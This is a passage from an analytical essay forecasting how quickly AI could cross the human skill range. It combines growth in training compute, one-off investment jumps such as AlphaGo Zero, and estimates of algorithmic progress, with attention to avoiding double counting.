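It is less clear whether the trend has held. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 5 times a year in November 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. But the record for the largest single run suggests a slowdown. Starting again from GPT-3, growth of 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest run at 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 is within that range at 5 × 10²⁶. The same growth would give 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached about half of the lower figure. Between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the record grew at 1.8 times a year.

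One slow interval of 14 months is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially when both estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Another developer may also have trained a larger model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute.

A shortage of hardware probably does not explain the gap. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Those runs would total roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than GPT-6 Astra used, and the site had this capacity nine months before that model came out. Developers seem to have had enough chips for a larger run and used them for other things.

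Capacity, however, is growing more slowly than 5 times a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has grown at the same rate since August 2024. If training runs also became about 1.5 times longer each year, as they have since 2018, a developer filling the largest data centre could still increase its training compute 5 times a year. If run length stayed the same, the developer would have to spread each run over several sites to sustain that growth.

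### Which training runs to count

The table shows how g varies with the choice of runs, and how many years each choice implies for a width of 2 OOMs. The growth rates for GPT models and record runs come from the compute estimates and release dates of the first and last model in each row.

| Training runs counted | Period | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
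| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's main models, GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra | 2018–2026 | 8.5 times | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| Ten largest models of any kind | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| Five largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5 times | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Ten largest models of any kind | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| Record run, GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra | 2020–2026 | 3.6 times | 0.56 | 3.6 |
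| Record run, GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 2023–2026 | 3.0 times | 0.48 | 4.2 |
| Most state-of-the-art models, compared with GPT-4 | 2023–2025 | under 1.6 times | under 0.19 | over 10 |

Training compute in OpenAI's own series grew so quickly because it started so low. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018. A month earlier, the vision model ResNeXt-101 had used nearly 500 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI could catch up with the frontier only once, so this growth rate is a poor guide to the next few years.

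The most literal meaning of "frontier" is the largest training run to date, but the growth rate of that record depends on only two models. A trend through the five or ten largest models is steadier. Most of those models are smaller than the record holder, but this doesn't matter, because a series that stays at a third of the record, for example, grows at the same rate as the record.

The bottom row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold each year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six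 months earlier.

The reason was a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI did not yet have the data or the time to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale, so it applied them to a smaller model.

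The growth rate of the largest runs is the better choice for g, with improvements in methods added separately. Using the bottom row for g would imply that crossing 2 OOMs takes more than ten years. That estimate is too long because AI improved rapidly over this period through better methods, which T = W / g leaves out.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra used almost five times as much.

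Reinforcement learning also affects what counts as training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, and holds pretraining constant. The total rises from 101 units to 110 after four months, 200 after eight months, and 1,100 after a year. The total grows by an OOM, mostly in the last four months, even though pretraining compute does not grow. Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that growth this fast could not continue for much more than another year.

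The total is the right measure for a forecast, because both stages make the model more capable. Epoch AI aims to record it in its database, including the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on. But if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, for example, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. A forecaster has to count compute by the same rule for W and g.

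A still broader measure would include all the compute a company uses for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. This spending helps developers find better algorithms, so it belongs with algorithmic progress rather than with g. Because final runs take a small share, a company could also make its next run several times larger by moving money from experiments.

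Growth of 4 to 5 times a year remains a reasonable range for the main estimate. It covers the trend for the largest language models since 2020 and the slower trend for the ten largest models of any kind since 2018. The recent record training runs are a reason to take the lower end seriously.

### First estimates of the crossing time

Combining the three reference widths with this range gives the first set of results, before any allowance for investment jumps or better algorithms.

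| Compute width | 4 times a year (0.60 OOMs) | 4.5 times a year (0.65 OOMs) | 5 times a year (0.70 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 OOMs | 3.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 4.2 OOMs | 7.0 years | 6.5 years | 6.0 years |

Uncertainty about the width affects the crossing time more than uncertainty about the growth rate does. The crossing takes 2.8 times as long with the largest width as with the smallest. Across Epoch AI's full interval for growth in the training compute of frontier language models, from 4 to 6 times a year, the 2-OOM crossing only shortens from 3.3 to 2.6 years.

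Uncertainty about growth would matter as much as uncertainty about the width only if g were much lower. For the 1.5-OOM crossing to take 6.5 years instead of 2.3, g would have to fall to 1.7 times a year. Growth between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra was close to that, at 1.8 times a year. If the record kept growing at 1.8 times a year, the three crossings would take about 6, 8 and 16 years.

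## Adding one-off investment jumps

A developer can also depart from the trend by suddenly spending far more than usual on one training run. This takes AI across part of the compute width in a single step. The size of such an investment jump, J, is the number of OOMs by which the run exceeds the trend, so a run ten times larger than the trend implies has J = 1. The remaining W − J OOMs take the usual time to cross, but the developer first needs time to obtain the chips and install them:

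T = build time + (W − J) / g

With W = 2, J = 1 and g = 0.65, the crossing takes 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 years, plus the build time. Without the jump it takes 3.1 years. The jump therefore saves about 1.5 years minus the build time, so it saves nothing if the build takes longer than that. The saving is the same for any width above 1 OOM, so it shortens narrow crossings by a larger fraction.

| Compute width | No jump | J = 1, no build time | J = 1, one-year build |
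|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 2.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 OOMs | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 4.2 OOMs | 6.5 years | 4.9 years | 5.9 years |

If J is as large as W, a single run covers the whole range and T is just the build time.

The formula assumes that the largest run stays the same size until the new hardware is ready, which may be too cautious. If runs instead keep growing during the build and the jump adds to that growth, the crossing ends after (W − J) / g years or when the hardware is ready, whichever is later. For the 2-OOM width with a one-year build, the crossing would take 1.5 years instead of 2.5.

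### Davidson's "wake-up"

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes how such a jump might happen. He expects governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies to "wake up" at some point to the possibility of AI producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and then to invest as fast as they can. He calls his numbers for this period "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

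He treats spending on the largest training run as the world's total spending on compute multiplied by the share of that compute the run uses. Chip production limits the total. He guesses that the total would grow at an instantaneous rate of about 22% a year, or 0.1 OOMs, based on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, wartime munitions output and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

The share can rise much faster. Davidson puts its realistic maximum at 10% of the compute available in a year, which a developer could reach by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. In 2022, the largest known run was 3 to 4 OOMs below that maximum. He expected runs to grow faster than the world's stock of chips, which would narrow the gap to 1 to 3 OOMs if the crossing began before 2030.

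He guesses that the pace is one OOM every two years, though his summary figures imply one every three. He also thinks developers could conceivably add 2 OOMs in one year, or take four years to add one. In the fastest case, a single buyer might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and make the largest training run 100 times bigger.

g already includes much of this growth. If a rising share adds an OOM every two years, then adding Davidson's figures for chip production and for recent gains in computing per dollar gives 0.68 OOMs a year, which is about how fast training compute has grown since 2020. Only his fast case, in which the share rises by two OOMs in one year, would be a true jump. It would raise training compute by 2.2 OOMs in total that year, about 1.5 more than the trend.

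### Telling a jump from trend growth

Because g already includes the ordinary yearly rise in budgets, J should include only what exceeds it. A forecaster can measure J by fitting the trend without the run in question and subtracting the growth that the trend predicts:

J = log₁₀(new run / earlier run) − g × years between them

The table applies this to the record runs since GPT-3, with g = 0.65.

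| Runs compared | Years apart | Actual growth | Trend growth | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.8 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | −0.1 |
| Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.2 | 0.3 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs | −0.5 |

None of these runs is a jump. GPT-4 helped set the trend, so its value of zero is not an independent result, but the other two runs came later. To count as a jump, a positive J would also have to exceed the error in the estimates, since a factor-of-3 error in one run is enough to produce a false jump of 0.5 OOMs.

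Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a related rule in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They classed a model as "large-scale" if its compute was enough standard deviations above that of models released around the same time. But they picked the models by intuition first and justified the threshold afterwards, so a forecaster who fixes the threshold in advance has a stricter test.

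Whether a run counts as a one-off jump also depends on which earlier run it is compared with. A run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2027 would be six times the size of GPT-6 Astra after only six months, but it would return to the trend that Grok 4 was on. A forecast that projects growth from Grok 4 at 0.65 OOMs a year already includes this increase.

### What spending did from 2024 to 2026

Spending has grown much faster than Davidson guessed, but steadily. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. This spending, which includes chips and buildings, rises fivefold in three years, from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

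The 2026 figure is close to what the earlier trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found growth of 70% a year and projected $770 billion for 2026. Companies' own plans are similar. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year.

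Data centres have grown steadily as well. Epoch AI measures their capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The capacity of the largest site rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, whereas growth at the same pace would give about 5 million.

The nearest thing to a "wake-up" came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, then grew about 70% a year. Epoch AI also found that new computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year afterwards. By either measure, growth in 2023 was about 0.4 OOMs above the later trend. But the largest training runs didn't jump, since Grok 4's training compute was slightly below trend two years later. The extra chips went to many companies,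 which used much of the chips' time to answer users.

Davidson said he would be surprised if world spending on compute grew at an instantaneous rate above 40% a year. Capital spending growth of 70% a year is above that, at an instantaneous rate of 53%. The comparison is loose because his figure covers chip production in general, and AI chips have partly displaced other kinds.

Developers' shares of the world's compute, in contrast, have risen more slowly than Davidson guessed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. OpenAI's share therefore rose by 0.12 OOMs a year, a quarter of the pace Davidson guessed, and stood at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025.

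A further jump is still possible. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could perform 5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Davidson's 10% ceiling would allow a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 50 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, or 1.7 OOMs more. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would be 1.3 OOMs larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

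OpenAI could have made a smaller jump without new construction. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running all of them for four months at 40% utilisation would give 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments, and to coordinate one training run across many sites.

Nothing from 2024 to 2026 shows a jump in the largest training runs, so J = 0 is the better default. J = 1 is a scenario for a sudden change of policy.

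### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of a project spending above the trend. Sevilla and colleagues found that DeepMind's original AlphaGo, in late 2015, began a series of models 2 to 3 OOMs above the existing trend, which they attribute to the larger budgets of big companies. But they compared these models with ordinary models of the time, whereas J measures a run against the frontier trend.

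They also cite an estimate that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 2.6 years before GPT-3. Running the trend backwards from GPT-3 at 0.65 OOMs a year gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for that date. AlphaGo Zero used more than 30 times as much, so J was about 1.5.

This depends on a disputed figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute. One Epoch AI table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, which would put AlphaGo Zero below the trend. The lower figure may leave out the simulated games, which Epoch AI says took most of the compute.

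Cost estimates support the higher figure. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training cost $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive run of its time, and $40 million for GPT-4. At the higher figure, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, DeepMind would have got about two thirds as much computation per dollar as OpenAI later did, which is plausible for older chips. At the lower figure, it would have got about 500 times less.

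A jump of 1.5 OOMs, which would take 2.3 years at the trend rate, covers three quarters of the 2-OOM width for Go. Investment was not the only reason AlphaGo Zero climbed past the best players in 25 hours, because DeepMind had also found a better way for it to learn the game.

The jump put the largest training run above the trend only temporarily. At the trend rate, the largest run would have grown about 50-fold in the 2.6 years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had reached this scale several years ahead of the trend for a single game, and the rest of the field then caught up.

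### What limits a jump

New data centres take a long time to build. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and is planned to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, 16 months later. Meta's Hyperion had none in December 2024, and Meta plans to have 3.7 million there three years later. A jump of 1 OOM saves only 1.5 years before subtracting build time, so a developer starting from an empty site might gain little or nothing.

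Renting existing data centres is quicker. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably already had a million or more, so Colossus 1 would have increased Anthropic's capacity by at most 30%, or 0.1 OOMs.

The supply of chips would limit a larger jump. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, as the two bottlenecks in 2025. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, according to the sources Davidson found. In the short run, a developer that wants ten times as many chips has to outbid other buyers. In May 2026, Epoch AI attributed the tight supply of AI chips mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rental prices for these chips had already risen by about 30% that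 year.

The cost of a run also understates how much money a developer needs upfront. Cottier and colleagues' $40 million for GPT-4 covers only energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. They found that training costs for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would take the largest run past $1 billion by 2027. At the faster rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, a factor of 3.5 a year, it would have passed $1 billion in late 2025. At that point, a run ten times larger than the trend would cost over $10 billion, and buying its hardware would cost several times more.

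Even the largest companies are now short of spare cash. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted in its latest quarter, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The whole industry cannot increase its spending tenfold at once. Its capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, so ten times as much would be almost 10%. A tenfold jump in the compute used for the largest training run would have to come mainly from concentrating existing chips in one project.

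Concentrating chips uses up room for later growth. If the room is exactly 1 OOM and a jump takes all of it, the largest run can then grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. At the stock's recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, or 0.52 OOMs, the second OOM of a 2-OOM width takes 1.9 years instead of 1.5. With Davidson's guess for chip production and recent gains in computing per dollar, the stock grows by only 0.2 OOMs a year, and the second OOM takes about five years. In that case the jump saves no time in reaching expert level, because a developer that followed the trend would hit the same ceiling after about two years.

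Davidson concludes from this that if developers enlarge their training runs before AI becomes very capable, they leave less room for a sudden jump later, when it would be most dangerous. He does not recommend doing so, because larger runs today could also cause the "wake-up" and bring powerful AI years sooner.

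## Including algorithmic progress without counting it twice

The crossing times so far leave out better algorithms, which makes them too long. To correct this, forecasters divide the width by the growth of *effective compute*, or training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Growth rates in OOMs add, so if algorithms improve by *a* OOMs a year, the crossing time is:

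T = W / (g + a)

A reasonable value for a is 0.5 OOMs a year, which means algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Adding the 0.65 from training compute gives 1.15 OOMs a year, or 14-fold annual growth. The three reference widths of 1.5, 2 and 4.2 OOMs then take about 1.3, 1.7 and 3.7 years to cross, compared with 2.3, 3.1 and 6.5 years from compute alone.

Greenblatt uses almost the same total, about a 15-fold gain a year, or 1.2 OOMs. Subtracting 0.65 OOMs for training compute leaves a 3.4-fold yearly gain from algorithms. He mentions the total in passing, so it is only mild support for the choice of 0.5. Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 0.2 to almost 1.8 OOMs.

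### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare an old model with a new one that used the same training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), this implies that algorithms became 2 to 5 times as efficient each year.

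Such pairs are rare, so most researchers fit an equation to many models. The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D, but lets both become more effective over time:

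effective N = N × e^(α′t)  and  effective D = D × e^(β′t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The fit finds the values of α′ and β′ that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones with the same N and D. Compute is proportional to N × D, so adding the two rates gives the growth in effective compute. By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×), or 0.43 OOMs per year.

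The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which can bias the result, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A developer with better algorithms may choose to use less data. Good results from small datasets then make the fit underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In experiments that keep algorithms fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit put it near 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate may be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole 0.43 OOMs, only 0.05 would remain, or 12% a year.

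Whitfill does not treat this as a firm correction, because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the best algorithms also gather the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at anywhere from 16.5% to 93%, depending on which kind of developer was more common.

Later studies tried to separate compute from algorithms more carefully. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute within the three LLaMA families and subtracted it from the improvement at the frontier. They attributed the rest to algorithms, which they estimated improved by a factor of about 6 a year. The effect of compute differs so much among the three families that the estimate ranges from 1 to 50.

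After allowing for differences between developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain on MMLU-Pro over about 1.6 years, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. That is a factor of 3.5 per year. On a test of competition mathematics, the gain was 11-fold, or a factor of 4.4 per year.

Other methods give similar numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes about 3 times a year to algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this figure agrees closely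 with the 2024 estimate and with a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a model can be cheap to run even if it was expensive to train.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest figures come from experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data was worth 12 times the compute and better model designs 3.7 times. Together, the 2025 data and design were worth only about 15 times the compute, far less than the 44 times given by multiplying the two gains. This comes to 1.57 times, or 0.2 OOMs, a year.

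This rate is probably too low for frontier models. Many innovations help only in larger runs, and the experiments left out synthetic data, which developers generate with other models. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits most of the gains to data, but thinks that reinforcement learning and new model designs have begun to contribute more. Whether the gains come from data or algorithms makes no difference to T, because both count towards a in the same way. It does affect how long the gains can last, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to what better selection can achieve.

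The highest figures measure how quickly small models catch up with older, larger ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. On a weighted average, that compute falls 60-fold each year, or by 1.76 OOMs.

Catching up to the frontier is easier than advancing it, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation does not let a developer exceed the best model it already has. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, while larger training runs alone could explain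 all the improvement at the frontier. A crossing ends when the first AI reaches expert level, so the frontier rate is the relevant one.

The estimates also depend on the skill. Lifland's survey *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds gains of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on text prediction and general exams, but more than 10 times a year on mathematics and coding. His overall best guess is 6.3 times a year. Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, now guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, because he includes post-training.

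*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the gains from individual innovations to estimate algorithmic progress of 2.1× a year. This estimate raises a deeper problem, discussed below. The table shows how each estimate changes the time needed to cross 2 OOMs when training compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
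|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.57 times | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1 times | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed to match GPT-2 | 2.5 times | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fit to 231 language models | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running models | 3 times | 0.48 | 1.8 |
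| Mertens and colleagues | Fit to 809 models on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Lifland | Survey of estimates | 6.3 times | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI | Personal best guess, with post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| MIRI | Smaller models catching up | 60 times | 1.76 | 0.8 |

The value 0.5 is close to the estimates from large samples of models and from prices. It may be too low for mathematics and coding, or for periods when post-training improves quickly. Using a single value also treats *a* as constant, although AI may speed up the research behind it.

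### The rule against double counting

Whether to add *a* depends on how the forecaster measured the width. Suppose one model matched the average human, and another, released two years later, matched the best experts. At the rates above, the later model used 1.3 OOMs more training compute, and better algorithms contributed the equivalent of 1 OOM. With fixed algorithms, the developer would have needed 2.3 OOMs more compute. The forecaster could therefore use a width of 1.3 or 2.3 OOMs, and divide it by the growth rate with or without *a*. Only two of these four calculations give the true crossing time of two years.

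| Width | Growth rate | Crossing time | Treatment of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 OOMs of training compute, read off the two models | 0.65, compute only | 2.0 years | Counted once, in the width |
| 2.3 OOMs with algorithms fixed | 1.15, compute and algorithms | 2.0 years | Counted once, in the growth rate |
| 1.3 OOMs of training compute, read off the two models | 1.15, compute and algorithms | 1.1 years | Counted twice |
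| 2.3 OOMs with algorithms fixed | 0.65, compute only | 3.5 years | Left out |

Forecasters should therefore divide a width measured with fixed algorithms by the growth rate of effective compute. If the width is instead the difference in training compute between models released years apart, better algorithms have already made it smaller, so they should divide by the growth rate of training compute alone.

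The second kind of width is reliable only while compute and algorithms keep growing in the same proportion. Suppose training compute grew at only 1.8 times a year, as the record did between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while algorithms improved at their old pace. Dividing 1.3 OOMs by the slower growth of compute would give 5.1 years, which is too long. Converting to a fixed-algorithm width first avoids this error, because dividing 2.3 OOMs by the new combined growth of 0.76 OOMs a year gives the correct answer of 3.0 years.

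All three reference widths should be divided by the growth rate of effective compute. In the brain-size model, everyone learns by the same algorithm, and the Go estimate comes from the training curves of one program. Greenblatt compared successive models, but his 4.2 OOMs are in effective compute, so they already include the contribution of better algorithms.

His comparison of o1 with o3 is less clear, because he acknowledges that better methods and data may have made the gap in effective compute more than tenfold. If they added 0.2 OOMs, the gain would fall from 1 SD per OOM to 0.83, and the implied width would rise from 5 OOMs to 6.

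| Compute width | Compute only | Algorithms add 0.2 OOMs a year | Algorithms add 0.5 | Algorithms add 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 OOMs | 3.1 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 4.2 OOMs | 6.5 years | 4.9 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |

The estimates of *a* come mostly from language models, so the 2-OOM row also assumes that Go programs improve at the same rate. They may improve faster or slower.

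Some widths already include an unknown share of algorithmic progress. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits old and new models together, the width from average human to domain expert is 3.9 OOMs, compared with about 5.1 within the LLaMA families. Training compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year and the paper puts algorithmic progress at 0.77, so effective compute grows by 1.42 OOMs a year. At that rate, crossing the 5.1-OOM width takes 3.6 years. Crossing the 3.9-OOM width would take 2.8 years, which is too short because it counts some algorithmic progress twice. Using only the growth in training compute gives 6.0 years for the same width, which is too long because it leaves out the algorithmic progress that the width doesn't include.

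Measuring how fast capability itself improves also avoids counting algorithmic progress twice. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale. At that rate, going from average human to domain expert, a distance of 1.99 units, takes 3.6 years. This method needs no separate estimates for compute and algorithms, but it cannot predict what happens if one of them slows down.

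### When algorithms do not multiply compute by a constant

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, worth the same factor in a small run as in a large one. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report calls this a serious flaw. The reviewer cites experiments on speech that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. Apart from a minimum that neither can go below, the loss falls as follows:

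LSTM: loss ∝ compute^(−0.167)

Transformer: loss ∝ compute^(−0.197)

The two perform equally well at 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, the transformer pulls ahead, and an LSTM needs more compute to match it by a factor of:

gain = (transformer's compute / 3.5 × 10¹⁸)^0.18

Using a transformer is therefore equivalent to having about 10 times as much compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and 33 times as much at 10²⁷. The gain rises by a factor of about 150 over the range the reviewer was considering, from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP. A forecast that used the gain measured at 10²⁴ would underestimate the gain at 10³⁶ by that factor. With three such changes of architecture, the forecast would be too low by a factor of several million.

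The human range is much narrower than 12 OOMs, so the effect on T is smaller. Suppose a forecaster measured the range's width on an older architecture, and developers use a newer one with this advantage throughout the crossing. Each OOM of training compute is then worth 1.18 OOMs on the older architecture. Effective growth rises from 1.15 to 1.27 OOMs a year, which shortens the 2-OOM crossing from 1.7 years to 1.6 and the 4.2-OOM crossing from 3.7 to 3.3.

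Gundlach and colleagues found a larger difference for language. They removed improvements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9 in these small runs, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7. All of these gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study inferred for the period since 2014.

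They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which replaced earlier advice to put more of the compute into size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain.

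The extrapolation is long, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also had to take their figures for some innovations from other studies. But the data in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study do not rule out Gundlach and colleagues' explanation. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, the equation fitted about as well as their preferred version. They also warned that their 22,000-fold figure does not account for the effect of scale.

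If much of the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers of the same design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, only because the runs are getting larger. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no growth.

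This creates another way to count the same progress twice, because the width and the rate of algorithmic progress may refer to different algorithms. With training compute growing at 0.65 OOMs a year, the example implies about 0.22 OOMs a year of apparent progress over LSTMs. Adding that to the growth rate would cut the time to cross a 2-OOM width from 3.1 years to 2.3, but this is a mistake if the forecaster measured the width on transformers. The same range would be about 2.7 OOMs wide for LSTMs, and crossing it at the combined rate of 0.87 OOMs a year would again take 3.1 years.

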